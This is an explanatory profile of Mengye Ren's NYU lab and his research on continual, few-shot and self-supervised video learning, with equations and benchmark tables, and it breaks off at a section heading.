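# Mengye Ren's Agentic Learning AI Lab at New York University

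## What is the lab, who runs it and what does it want to achieve?

The Agentic Learning AI Lab is a machine-learning research group at New York University (NYU). Mengye Ren, an assistant professor of computer science and data science, runs the lab, which dates from 2022. The lab states on its home page that it aims to develop learning algorithms that let future "agentic AI" learn and adapt flexibly in the real world. An agent, in this usage, is a system that perceives and acts over time, such as a household robot or a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. Most of the group's papers are about video or about large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots. Its main focus is machine learning, but some of its results matter for AI safety and for forecasting.

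### Ren and the lab's place at NYU

According to the Agentic Learning AI Lab's *Mengye Ren* page, Ren earned a PhD in computer science at the University of Toronto, where Richard Zemel and Raquel Urtasun advised him. From 2017 to 2021 he worked on self-driving vehicles as a senior research scientist at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group and Waabi. He was then a visiting faculty researcher at Google Brain in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, before joining NYU.

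Ren probably joined NYU in the second half of 2022. NYU's biographies of him don't include a start date, but the lab was founded in 2022, and the first NYU course he lists teaching is Machine Learning in spring 2023.

Ren's post spans computer science, which at NYU belongs to the Courant Institute, and the Center for Data Science (CDS), which has its own PhD students and includes Ren on its *Joint Faculty* page. Ren's students also list their lab as CILVR (Computational Intelligence, Learning, Vision, and Robotics), an umbrella for NYU faculty, research scientists, postdocs and students across AI. Its professors include Yann LeCun and Kyunghyun Cho. The Agentic Learning AI Lab is in effect Ren's own team within CILVR. Research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, started separately at CILVR, which announced in October 2022 that Sam Bowman and He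 He were setting up a group for it.

### A fixed dataset or a continuous stream

In talks, Ren explains the lab's programme by contrasting how today's models learn with how people do. In his abstract for a February 2026 seminar (NYU Courant, *CDS Seminar Series*, 2026), he describes current models as acquiring knowledge mainly through offline, i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") learning. In i.i.d. training, developers assemble one large dataset and a program draws examples from it at random, so a picture of a giraffe may follow one of a teapot, and every batch has much the same mix. When training ends, the developers usually freeze the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, and release the model.

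In the abstract for an undated talk in the Simons Foundation's *Machine Learning at the Flatiron Institute Seminar*, Ren contrasts i.i.d. training with the online, lifelong experience of people and other real-world agents. People see things in sequence rather than in shuffled order, and most of what they see is unlabeled.

Suppose a home robot has learned to recognise a few hundred household objects through i.i.d. training. Its owner then holds a new garlic press up to the camera once and names it. The next day, the robot should be able to fetch the garlic press and still recognise the objects it learned earlier, such as a corkscrew.

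Learning the garlic press from one or a handful of examples is few-shot learning. One well-known method, which Ren (2025), in *Continual Learning, Few-Shot Learning, Meta-Learning*, teaches to graduate students, relies on representations: the lists of numbers by which a network encodes an image. The robot averages the representations of the few examples it has of each object to get a "prototype" for that object:

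$$p_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x \in S_k} f(x)$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of examples of object $k$ and $f(x)$ is the network's representation of image $x$. The robot identifies a new image by picking the object whose prototype is nearest to the image's representation. To add the garlic press, it stores one more prototype and changes no weights. This works only if $f$ already separates garlic presses from corkscrews, which depends on what the network learned before.

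Today's large models can also use in-context learning, in which the model receives the owner's example along with the question and works out the answer from both. Ren writes this as $y = g((x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n), x)$, where the training examples are part of the input to the function $g$ and the weights are not optimised. This is fast and often works well, but the robot loses what it learned about the garlic press as soon as the example drops out of the input, unless another part of the system stores the example and puts it back.

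The alternative is to change the weights. But if the robot's software trains the network only on pictures of the garlic press, the weights that helped it recognise corkscrews can change too. The robot may become very good at recognising garlic presses but unable to tell a corkscrew from a ladle. Researchers call this loss of earlier knowledge during training on new material catastrophic forgetting.

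Replay is the most direct remedy. The system keeps some of its old examples and trains on them again alongside the new ones, so the corkscrew gets a regular refresher. Variants store representations in place of raw images, or use a second network to generate stand-ins for the old data. Another approach keeps no old data and instead protects the weights that mattered most. Kirkpatrick and colleagues published the standard version in 2017 under the name elastic weight consolidation, and it is compact enough to give in full:

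$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i (\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

The network first learns task A, arriving at weights $\theta^*_A$. While it learns task B, the first term measures its errors on B and the second penalises changes to each weight $\theta_i$ from its old value. The factor $F_i$ estimates how sensitive performance on A is to that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The method assumes that many different settings of the weights do about equally well on A, so some of them should also work well on B.

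All of this belongs to continual learning (also called lifelong learning), which means learning from a stream of changing data while keeping what was learned before. Ren distinguishes it from online learning, a term people often use loosely for the same thing. Online learning only requires that data arrive in sequence, so a robot that practises in one unchanging room is learning online, even though the statistics of its data don't change. In continual learning they do, and Ren studies it because "The world is not a dataset that allows you to get IID samples."

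In the textbook version, the learner has limited memory and works through a series of tasks without revisiting earlier ones, then must do well on all of them at the end. Ren also hopes the learner will do more than avoid forgetting. Learning tasks A and B should make task C easier, and a learner that knows A and B should be able to combine them. Some task orders should work better than a random one, as a school curriculum does.

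Two more ideas recur throughout the lab's work. Meta-learning trains a system on many small learning problems so that it becomes quick at new ones. The robot's developers might run it through thousands of miniature episodes, each with a few unfamiliar objects to learn and a short test. A whole learning experience then plays the part that a single example plays in ordinary training:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\; \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, L(x; \theta, \phi)$$

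The inner minimisation adjusts $\theta$ to learn one small problem $D$. The outer minimisation adjusts $\phi$, which might be the starting weights or the representation, so that the inner learning works well on average across problems.

Self-supervised learning uses no labels. The system learns by predicting or matching parts of the data, for example by predicting what the next moment of a video will contain. A robot whose camera runs all day collects hours of footage but perhaps only two or three spoken object names, so most of what it could learn has to come this way.

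Ren tells students that if the representations are ready, continual learning amounts to memorising a sequence of new tasks. Some successful methods work this way, training a representation once, offline, then freezing the network and storing small task-specific additions. He then asks what happens if the representations also have to be built sequentially, and much of the lab's video research addresses this harder case. For example, a robot that has only ever seen kitchens may lack the features it needs to tell surgical instruments apart, and storing more prototypes would not supply them.

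Other researchers have meanwhile made substantial progress with frozen networks. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes a robot agent that improves with experience by revising its own notes and code while the model's weights stay fixed, with tests on a benchmark of 42 simulated two-armed tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts a language-model agent as a continual learner if experience updates the lasting state of the software around the model, the model's weights, or both. Under that definition, the contrast between a frozen model and a learning person is less stark than in Ren's abstracts.

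*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues, on the other side, that stored notes are the fast half of a learning system and that the slow half, which consolidates experience into durable knowledge, is still missing. Ren's stated view is similar. In the seminar abstract, he accepts that models adapt somewhat in context but calls it crucial that they acquire and consolidate new concepts after deployment. The lab does not insist that learning happen in the model's weights, though. One of its methods, Context Tuning, improves few-shot adaptation without changing them.

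In the first lecture of a graduate course, *Embodied Learning and Vision*, Ren (2025) also raises a more basic objection, that a real-world agent may hardly need to learn at all. A finite set of abstract rules can describe endlessly many situations, so an agent with the right rules built in could handle a room it has never seen. The opposing argument is that something will always be unknown and that no agent can store all existing knowledge. Ren adds an intermediate position, that the rules may exist but are hard to write down, and that compressing raw experience may be the realistic way to get them.

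The same lecture compares the roughly 20 hours a person takes to learn to drive with the hundreds of millions of examples that machine learning needs. The comparison is a little unfair, since a learner driver already has many years of practice at seeing and moving. But those years may be why 20 hours is enough, which if anything strengthens the lab's reason for studying long, ordinary experience.

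### Three research areas

The lab divides its work into three areas: visual experience, adaptive agents and foundation models, and the learning of concepts. The areas overlap. The lab lists twenty papers for Ren, dated from December 2023 to March 2026, and four of them appear under two areas.

According to the Agentic Learning AI Lab's *Learning from Visual Experience* page, computer vision has done well with "iconic" images, in which a single subject fills the frame, but much less well with long egocentric videos, which are filmed from the viewpoint of the person or robot acting, for example with a head-mounted camera. Egocentric video is the lab's main example of naturalistic experience, the uncurated data that an agent would actually encounter. Such footage is useful to a learner because objects move and successive frames show the same scene from slightly different angles. But the setting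 keeps changing, for example from half an hour at a desk to a staircase and then a street, whereas a shuffled dataset would mix these scenes together. The lab wants algorithms efficient enough to learn from this stream on the device itself, and it expects the resulting representations to help with planning and visual assistance.

The second area includes language models. A foundation model is a large network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The Agentic Learning AI Lab says in its *Adaptive Agents and Foundation Models* summary that it aims to build agents that continuously absorb new knowledge and compress it into reusable representations, so that their responses stay up to date. The lab lists "safety alignment" among the uses, along with personalisation and customisation by third parties, and names news forecasting as an application.

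Judging by the papers, safety is a minor theme. Only one of the ten under this heading, a December 2023 study, is explicitly about unsafe behaviour. It examines what language models learn and forget when their fine-tuning data (the material for a further round of training) contain harmful examples. Further training matters for safety because a customer who can retrain a model after release can also weaken the safe behaviour its developer built in, and catastrophic forgetting is one way that can happen. News forecasting instead tests how well a model with fixed knowledge performs as the world changes.

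The Agentic Learning AI Lab argues that lifelong learning requires turning raw inputs into abstract concepts that combine into more complex ones. Few-shot learning is central to this work. The group has worked on teaching large models new words and new visual categories, and it is moving on to functional and relational concepts. "Garlic press" names a kind of object, "something to crush with" is a functional concept, and "inside" is a relational one. A robot with all three could put a garlic press inside a drawer, or crush garlic with a flat knife if the press is missing.

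### People and teaching

As of July 2026, the NYU Center for Data Science's *PhD Students* list named Ren as an adviser to two students, Ryan Teehan and Ying Wang. Ren is Teehan's only adviser and advises Wang jointly with LeCun. According to the lab's *Ryan Teehan* and *Ying Wang* pages, Teehan studies abstraction and reasoning, particularly in language, and Wang studies multimodal learning and world models, which are networks that predict how a situation will unfold.

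The CDS list leaves out doctoral students in computer science, and the available information about them is older. Chris Hoang, a PhD student at Courant, works with Ren on visual perception. He was a teaching assistant for Ren in spring 2025 and published a paper with him that October. Yanlai Yang was a third-year computer science PhD student advised by Ren around autumn 2024, when Yang started as a visiting researcher at Meta, and is an author on lab papers up to March 2026. The lab also takes master's students. According to the lab's page on Anurup Naskar, Ren and Ying Wang supervise Naskar's master's work on systems that combine vision and language.

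Many of the lab's papers have co-authors from outside the group. Brenden Lake, who studies how people and machines learn concepts, co-wrote one paper on learning from a child's head-camera recordings and another on teaching new words to language models. The cognitive scientist Michael Mozer co-wrote a study of forgetting in language models. Zemel, Ren's former adviser, co-wrote two papers about continual learning, and LeCun co-wrote two about video and planning. This mix of collaborators fits a programme that takes human learning as its model.

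Ren also teaches the lab's subject in a graduate course on embodied learning and vision, which first ran in spring 2025 and is on his teaching list again for spring 2026. "Embodied" means that the learner has a body, or at least a position in a scene, as a robot or a car does. Ren uses self-driving as the recurring test case because it requires perception, prediction, planning and some reading of other people's intentions all at once. Students in the 2025 class had to demonstrate their projects in an embodied environment, such as a simulated home, a self-driving simulator or a collection of first-person videos. One project topic Ren proposed was continual learning for embodied agents, including what an agent should store and how it should replay experience under physical constraints.

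## What did Ren work on before NYU?

Much of Ren's research in Toronto, as a PhD student and at Uber's self-driving unit, was about learning from imperfect data, such as datasets with wrong labels or new classes with only one labelled picture. He then worked with Hinton at Google on whether a network can learn without backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to change its weights. His NYU lab has continued both lines of work.

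### Learning which training examples to trust

Large datasets often contain wrong labels, and some classes are much rarer than others. A self-driving dataset, for example, has many ordinary cars but few ambulances. One remedy is to weight the training examples so that some count for more. Researchers usually based these weights on the model's loss on each example, which measures how wrong its prediction is. But a high loss can mean either that the label is wrong, so the example should count for less, or that the class is rare and the model has barely learned it, so the example should count for more.

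In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018), Ren, Zeng and colleagues argued that the problem of training on noisy or imbalanced data is ill-defined without a reference for good performance. They used a small set of clean, balanced examples as that reference, and gave a training example weight only if learning from it would reduce the loss on the clean set.

Ideally, one would train the network to completion under many different weightings and keep the best, but this is far too expensive. The method instead chooses new weights for every small batch of training examples. (To avoid confusion with the example weights, "parameters" below means the network's own weights.)

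1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch of clean ones.
2. Take a trial gradient step on the training batch, with each example's weight $\epsilon_i$ left as a variable. A gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and a gradient step moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction.
3. Measure how the loss on the clean batch would change if each $\epsilon_i$ went up slightly.
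4. Give zero weight to any example that would raise the clean loss, and scale the other weights to sum to one.
5. Go back to the original parameters and take the real step with these weights.

The third step has a simple form. If $f_i$ is the loss on training example $i$, $\theta$ the parameters and $\alpha$ the step size, the trial step gives

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \theta - \alpha \sum_i \epsilon_i \nabla f_i(\theta)$$

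Raising $\epsilon_i$ therefore moves the parameters by $-\alpha \nabla f_i(\theta)$ per unit. By the chain rule, the clean loss $L_v$ changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{\partial L_v(\hat\theta(\epsilon))}{\partial \epsilon_i}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\alpha\, \nabla L_v(\theta) \cdot \nabla f_i(\theta)$$

The dot denotes an inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries. The inner product is positive when the training example and the clean set would move the parameters in broadly the same direction, in which case giving the example more weight lowers the clean loss.

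Suppose a batch has three images whose inner products with the clean gradient are 2, 1 and −1. The third might be a ship mislabelled as a frog. Setting the negative value to zero and dividing each value by the total gives weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The step size $\alpha$ cancels out in the division. If every inner product is negative, all the weights are zero and the network learns nothing from that batch.

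Ren and colleagues tested their method on imbalanced data by training a small network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s, using a clean set of ten images. With 200 times as many 9s as 4s, the method's error rate rose by only about 2%, while standard remedies such as resampling did much worse.

To test the method on label noise, they randomly changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The method was given 1,000 correctly labeled images, so they fine-tuned some of the other networks on the same images to make the comparison fair.

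| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.0% | 50.7% |
| Ordinary, then fine-tuning on clean images | 78.7% | 54.5% |
| Random example weights | 86.1% | 58.0% |
| Random example weights, then fine-tuning | 86.6% | 58.5% |
| Learned example weights | 86.9% | 61.3% |

Random weights did surprisingly well, accounting for nearly all of the improvement on CIFAR-10. Ren and colleagues suggested that they act as a strong regulariser, which stops a network from memorising its training data. The evidence for learned weights is stronger with a different kind of label noise. When all the wrong labels were for one "background" class, as might happen if annotators overlook objects, learned weights reached 86.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and random weights only 69.5%. But stopping ordinary training early and fine-tuning on the same 100 clean images came close,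 at 85.2%.

The method takes about three times as long as ordinary training. It needs very little clean data. In one CIFAR-10 test, using just 15 clean images lowered accuracy by only about two points, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. Someone still has to know that those images are clean and represent the task. With no label noise at all, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

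Its main weakness is that it accounts for only the next training step, so it can give too little weight to an example whose benefit shows up later. Ren co-wrote a paper on this kind of problem, called "short-horizon bias", around the same time. Later researchers have pursued the same goal with different methods. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes how, in 2019, Shu and colleagues learned a function that turns an example's loss into a weight, instead of working out each weight separately.

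More recently, researchers have applied example weights to training data for language models. A survey, *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), calls reweighting one of the most prominent tools for data optimization and treats data selection as the special case in which rejected examples get zero weight. *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) includes a small test with GPT-2, an old language model, on a mix of clean and deliberately corrupted instruction examples. Every reweighting method tested beat equal weights.

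The most direct successor to Ren's method is *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026). Its method also weights training examples by their effect on a trusted set, but calculates that effect over long stretches of training. Ren's method looks only one or a few steps ahead, and the researchers found that moving close to that extreme significantly hurt performance. They trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers according to what people prefer, on about 155,000 human comparisons, with a smaller set of science, mathematics and coding comparisons as the target. Their weights cut the loss on unseen target comparisons by 15% relative to equal weights.

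### Making few-shot learning less artificial

In a typical episode of a 2018 few-shot benchmark, a model received one or five labelled images of each of five new classes, was tested on those five classes alone, and then started over. Ren and his co-authors removed these simplifications one at a time in three papers.

They began with the assumption that every image has a label and belongs to a class being taught. But a home robot's camera will also record unlabelled garlic presses, along with spoons, cats and much else. Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification*, added unlabelled images to each episode and used them to refine each class's prototype, or average representation. The method first computes prototypes from the labelled images. It then splits each unlabelled image among the classes according to distance, so that an image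 near the garlic-press prototype might count as 0.9 garlic press and 0.1 corkscrew, and computes the averages again:

$$\tilde p_c = \frac{\sum_i z_{i,c} f(x_i) + \sum_j \tilde z_{j,c}\, m_{j,c} f(\tilde x_j)}{\sum_i z_{i,c} + \sum_j \tilde z_{j,c}\, m_{j,c}}$$

Here $z_{i,c}$ is 1 if labelled image $x_i$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde z_{j,c}$ is the share of unlabelled image $\tilde x_j$ assigned to class $c$. The mask $m_{j,c}$, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of images far from the prototype, so that a picture of a cat has little effect on the prototype for garlic presses. A small network learns where to put the cut-off.

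To test this, they built a dataset called tieredImageNet, which puts each broad category, such as musical instruments, entirely in either the training set or the test set. With one labelled image for each of five classes, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 51.4%, even though half of the unlabelled images were irrelevant. Refining the prototypes of an ordinary few-shot network, without masks or special training, raised accuracy to 48.7%.

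These tests still covered only the new classes. In *Incremental Few-Shot Learning with Attention Attractor Networks*, Ren, Liao and colleagues (2018) also required the model to recognize the old ones. A network first learned 200 classes in the ordinary way. It then learned five more from one or five images each, without access to the old training images, and was tested on all 205. A classifier trained only on new objects, such as garlic presses, can learn to give the new classes high scores whatever the image shows. It then mislabels old objects, even though the weights for the old classes have not changed.

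Their remedy is a penalty on the new weights:

$$R = \sum_k (W_k - u_k)^\top \mathrm{diag}(e^{\gamma})\,(W_k - u_k)$$

$W_k$ holds the classifier's weights for new class $k$, $u_k$ is a point called an attractor, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly each weight is pulled towards it. The form resembles elastic weight consolidation, but it pulls new weights towards a learned point instead of protecting old ones. Each attractor is a blend of vectors for the old classes, with the most similar classes counting most. For example, the attractor for a new class of garlic presses might draw heavily on the vector for corkscrews, an old class. Meta-learning tunes the attractors over many practice episodes that test old and new classes together.

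With one image per new class, the method reached 56.1% accuracy on old and new classes combined, compared with 52.4% for the best earlier method and 30.0% for plain prototypes. The blending may not have mattered much, though, since a simpler version with one attractor for all new classes scored 56.2%. The short-horizon problem came up again, as regularisers they had tuned by looking a fixed number of training steps ahead worked much less well when the classifier trained to completion.

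The attractor method could add one batch of classes but could not store them and move on to the next. In *Wandering Within a World*, Ren, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2020) replaced separate episodes with a continuous stream. A simulated agent wandered through 3D scans of 90 indoor environments, sometimes returning to places it had seen. Each sequence of 100 images included up to 40 objects. For each image, the model had to identify a highlighted object or classify it as new, and sometimes received a label afterward.

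Their model stores one prototype per object and updates it as a running average. If a prototype $p$ already summarises $c$ images and the next representation is $h$, the basic update is

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{c\,p + h}{c+1}$$

A recurrent network supplies the context by carrying a state forward from one image to the next. It adjusts each image's representation and sets how far an object must be from every prototype to count as new. After several views of a sink and a fridge, for example, the model can take into account that the scene is probably a kitchen.

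In the indoor scenes with only some labels, this model scored 84.1 on average precision, a measure that combines recognising known objects with spotting new ones. Prototypes without context scored 76.4, and the strongest alternative, which adapted by gradient steps, scored about two points less than this model.

The contextual model was sometimes less accurate than plain prototypes. In a companion test with handwritten characters, only some of them labelled, it was right 92.9% of the time after three labelled examples of a character and a gap of 51 to 100 steps, compared with 96.8% for plain prototypes. Ren and colleagues found a similar reversal on another dataset and suggested that fluctuations in the recurrent network can make the prototypes less stable.

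The stream was still short and fairly controlled. The memory started empty for each sequence, the software supplied the outline of each object, and the network had already learned its representations from many training sequences.

### Unknown objects on the road

In driving, handling unfamiliar objects is also a matter of safety. A self-driving car should avoid a horse on the road even if its training data included no horses. Wong, Wang, Ren and colleagues at Uber addressed this problem for LiDAR in *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving* (2019). LiDAR is a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points.

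Their network learned to recognize four categories: vehicles, pedestrians, motorbikes and road. It gives every point a representation, and it produces a prototype for each known object it detects and one for the road. A point's score for a prototype falls with the squared distance between them. If all of a point's scores are below a learned constant, the system treats the point as unknown. It then groups unknown points that are close in both space and representation. The system should therefore group a horse's points into one unknown object without needing a "horse" category.

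The group counted an object as found if the predicted and true sets of points overlapped by more than half. By that standard, the system found 71% of unknown objects in ordinary driving scenes and 67% in a collection of rare objects, including forklifts, tractors and horses. The best alternative found 69% and 63%. The measure ignored false alarms, which could make a car brake for things that are not there.

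The scoring method comes from prototypical networks, the few-shot method that Ren had extended. Both lines of work also needed a "none of the above" option, which the indoor agent's "new" category provided a year later. But the driving system did not learn from what it found, so it would treat a second horse as unknown too. At Uber, Ren also studied how robust LiDAR detectors are to unusual objects, in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020).

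### Learning without backpropagation

All the systems above learn by backpropagation. The network first processes an input and stores the activity of its units. The algorithm then calculates the error at the output and sends it backwards, layer by layer, through the same connection weights. Early layers can't change until this signal reaches them.

*Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022), which Ren wrote with Kornblith, Hinton and others, gave two reasons to look for an alternative to backpropagation. The brain does not appear to have the symmetric backward connections or synchronised computation that backpropagation relies on, and backpropagation limits how far engineers can spread a network over parallel hardware.

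A forward gradient avoids the backward pass. The algorithm picks a random direction $v$, with one independent random number for each weight, and calculates during the forward pass how fast the loss would change if all the weights moved along $v$. This gives a single number, $g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the true gradient, without calculating $g$ itself. The estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat g = (g \cdot v)\, v$$

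If the random numbers have mean zero and variance one, this estimate is correct on average. For a single weight, however, it is

$$\hat g_i = g_i v_i^2 + v_i \sum_{j \neq i} g_j v_j$$

The first term averages to the right answer, $g_i$. The second averages to zero but contains a random contribution from every other weight, and its variance is $\sum_{j \neq i} g_j^2$. In a network with a million weights, the estimate for each weight therefore includes noise from the 999,999 others.

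One remedy is to perturb the activities of units instead of the weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights but only 1,000 output activities, which makes the variance about 1,000 times smaller. Multiplying the estimate for an output unit by the input from a connection then gives the update for that connection's weight.

This still wasn't enough for large networks, so Ren and colleagues also divided the network into many small parts, each with its own loss. They split it by depth, image patch and group of units, which gave one of the larger networks about a quarter of a million losses. The separate losses keep noise from one part out of the estimates for the others. The disadvantage is that each part improves its own prediction and doesn't learn to prepare useful information for later layers.

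On ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the method had an error rate of 58.4%, compared with 36.8% for backpropagation. The best result from feedback alignment, an older alternative that sends errors back through random weights, was 85.5%. Most of the 22-point gap between the method and backpropagation came from the local losses. With the same local losses and exact gradients, the error was still 54.4%, so noise in the gradient estimates explains only about 4 points.

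The method matched backpropagation on CIFAR-10, with 30.7% error against 33.6%, but both error rates were high. Ordinary image networks in Ren's reweighting paper had error rates below 8% on the same dataset with clean labels. A follow-up, *Can Forward Gradient Match Backpropagation?* (2023), replaced the purely random directions with gradients from local losses, which are better guesses at the direction of the true gradient.

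At NYU, Ren returned to the subject with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Wu and Ren (2025), in *Local Reinforcement Learning with Action-Conditioned Root Mean Squared Q-Functions*, introduced a method called ARQ. It builds on Hinton's 2022 Forward-Forward algorithm, in which each layer learns to be strongly active for real data and weakly active for fake data. In ARQ, the activity of each layer instead estimates a Q-value: the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The estimate is the standard deviation of the layer's $n$ output activities $y_i$, whose mean is $\bar y$:

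$$Q(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Each layer adjusts its estimate towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward $r$ just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. If the reward is 1, the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the best next action is worth 10, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, so a layer that estimated 8 raises its estimate. Layers share their activities, but no error signal passes between them.

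ARQ also takes the candidate action as an input. Artificial Dopamine, an earlier method without backpropagation, takes only the state and produces one output per action. In a simplified version of the game Breakout, feeding in the action raised ARQ's score from about 55 to about 85.

Wu and Ren tested ARQ on five miniature Atari games. On all five, it beat Artificial Dopamine and DQN, a well-known method from 2015 that uses backpropagation. In the main Breakout comparison, ARQ scored 88, Artificial Dopamine 64 and DQN 27.

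The results on five simulated movement tasks were more mixed. SAC, a stronger method trained with backpropagation, beat ARQ on four of them, by 895 to 771 on one running task but by less than 1% on two others. ARQ won on the fifth, a hopping task, by 516 to 319. Wu and Ren conclude that ARQ outperforms backpropagation on most tasks, which is true against DQN but not against SAC.

These are small problems, with three-layer networks and game screens of 10 by 10 squares, so they provide little evidence about whether the approach would work for large models. ARQ also relies on replay, so it does not yet learn directly from a continuous stream.

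## How does the lab teach machines from everyday video?

Many self-supervised vision methods take two random crops of a single photograph, sometimes change their colours, and train a network to give both crops nearly the same representation. If the photo shows one dog, both crops probably contain part of the dog, and the network learns to ignore differences such as position and lighting. In a street scene, one crop may show a cyclist and the other a parked van, and the training then wrongly teaches the network to treat them as the same thing.

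### Small objects in busy scenes

Ren and his colleagues at Uber used motion to find crops that do match. Xiong, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning from Flow Equivariance*, introduced a method called FlowE, which compares two frames of a driving video. It relies on optical flow, a map of where each pixel in one frame has moved to in the other. If a cyclist moves 40 pixels to the left, the part of the representation that encodes the cyclist should move 40 pixels to the left too. This property is called flow equivariance. FlowE keeps a separate representation for each location and minimises

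$$L_{\text{dense}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u} \lVert \hat p_t(u) - p_{t+\Delta}(u + m(u)) \rVert^2$$

Here $u$ runs over the $H \times W$ locations in the first frame, $m(u)$ is the optical flow at $u$, and $\hat p_t$ is the network's prediction of the later frame's representation $p_{t+\Delta}$. A slowly updated copy of the network produces $p_{t+\Delta}$, and using this copy helps stop the network from giving every location the same representation.

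The dense loss counts every location equally, which is a weakness. In BDD100K, a collection of dashcam videos from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, road covers 21% of the pixels and bicycles cover 0.05%, so a network can get a low loss while learning very little about bicycles.

Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *PooDLe*, added a second objective for small things. The method picks a random point in one frame, uses optical flow to find the same point in the other, and cuts a small crop around each. Because the crops are small and follow the same spot, they usually show the same object. The network averages ("pools") its representation over each crop and learns to match the averages across $K = 6$ pairs:

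$$L_{\text{pool}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat p_{t,k} - \bar p_{t+\Delta,k} \rVert^2$$

A small crop is much more likely to include part of a distant traffic light than a random pixel is to land on it, so using crops gives small objects more weight. The dense objective still covers the layout of the whole scene. PooDLe also needs a decoder because the network's upper layers use a coarse grid in which a pedestrian can disappear. The decoder combines the upper layers' output with finer detail from earlier layers.

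To test the result, the researchers froze the network and trained a simple classifier on top to label every pixel as road, person, car and so on. The score for each class is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. The table gives averages over classes. "Small" classes each cover less than 1% of the pixels.

| Training before the test | All classes | Small | Large |
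|---|---|---|---|
| FlowE on BDD100K | 35.7% | 12.2% | 49.3% |
| PooDLe on BDD100K | 39.2% | 18.3% | 51.4% |
| Labelled ImageNet photos | 36.7% | 27.2% | 42.2% |
| Labelled ImageNet photos, then PooDLe on BDD100K | 44.7% | 25.2% | 56.1% |

PooDLe's largest gains over FlowE were on small classes, as intended. But training on ImageNet's labelled photos, most of which show a single subject, still gave much better results on those classes, and the best overall score came from using both ImageNet and video.

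The parts of PooDLe depend on each other. In shorter training runs, adding the pooled objective to FlowE without the decoder raised the overall score only from 28.8% to 28.9% and lowered the score for small classes. The decoder with the dense objective alone reached 31.8%, and all three together reached 34.2%. Accuracy on small classes also dropped, from 16.0% to 12.3%, when the small crops grew to more than half of the larger view, probably because each crop then held several objects.

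PooDLe also worked on Walking Tours, ten long first-person videos of walks, mostly through cities. After further training on ADE20K, a labelled collection of varied scenes, it scored 41.0%, compared with 38.3% for DoRA, an earlier method that tracks objects through the same videos.

### Learning recognition and motion together

FlowE and PooDLe get their optical flow from a separate network, which learned from computer-generated scenes with known motion. Hoang and Ren (2025), in *Midway Network*, dropped this outside help and had one system learn about objects and motion together. It works on pairs of frames up to a second apart:

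1. An encoder turns each frame into a grid of representations.
2. An "inverse dynamics" module takes both grids and summarises what changed between them in a set of numbers called motion latents.
3. A "forward dynamics" module takes the first frame's grid and the motion latents, and predicts the second frame's grid.
4. The prediction error trains all the parts.

The system repeats this from coarse to fine, using each coarse prediction to refine its estimate of the motion. A standard network of this type tends to copy each location's content straight through, as if nothing had moved, so Hoang and Ren added gates that can reduce the copying. They also kept a conventional crop-matching objective on small regions to help with recognition.

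The table compares methods after training on 70,000 BDD100K videos. Recognition is the pixel-labelling score described earlier. Motion error, where lower is better, is the average distance in pixels between predicted and true optical flow on FlyingThings, a set of computer-generated scenes. DINO is a crop-matching method, and CroCo v2 learns by reconstructing hidden parts of one view using another.

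| Method | Network size | Recognition | Motion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Small | 36.7% | 16.8 |
| CroCo v2 | Small | 21.2% | 9.7 |
| Midway Network | Small | 39.7% | 7.3 |
| DINO | Larger | 44.0% | 17.4 |
| CroCo v2 | Larger | 16.3% | 6.1 |
| Midway Network | Larger | 48.2% | 7.0 |

Midway Network is the only one of the three that does well on both. PooDLe scored 35.1% for recognition in this comparison, but at a lower image resolution than its designers chose. At the resolution they chose, it had scored 39.2%, about the same as the small Midway Network.

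The motion scores were measured after further training on labelled examples of optical flow. When Hoang and Ren kept only the encoder and restarted the two dynamics modules from random weights, the error rose from 7.3 to 16.6, about as bad as DINO's. So most of what the system had learned about motion was in those modules, not in the image representations. Results were also weaker with less varied footage. After training on a single walk through Venice, Midway Network scored 33.4% on ADE20K, behind DoRA at 35.2% and the higher-resolution PooDLe at 36.6%.

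Hoang and Ren suggest using the forward module for planning. Ren lists a related 2026 workshop paper, *LaMo*, written with Azwar Abdulsalam and Hoang, about a world model that uses latent representations of motion to predict far ahead.

### Learning from a stream in order

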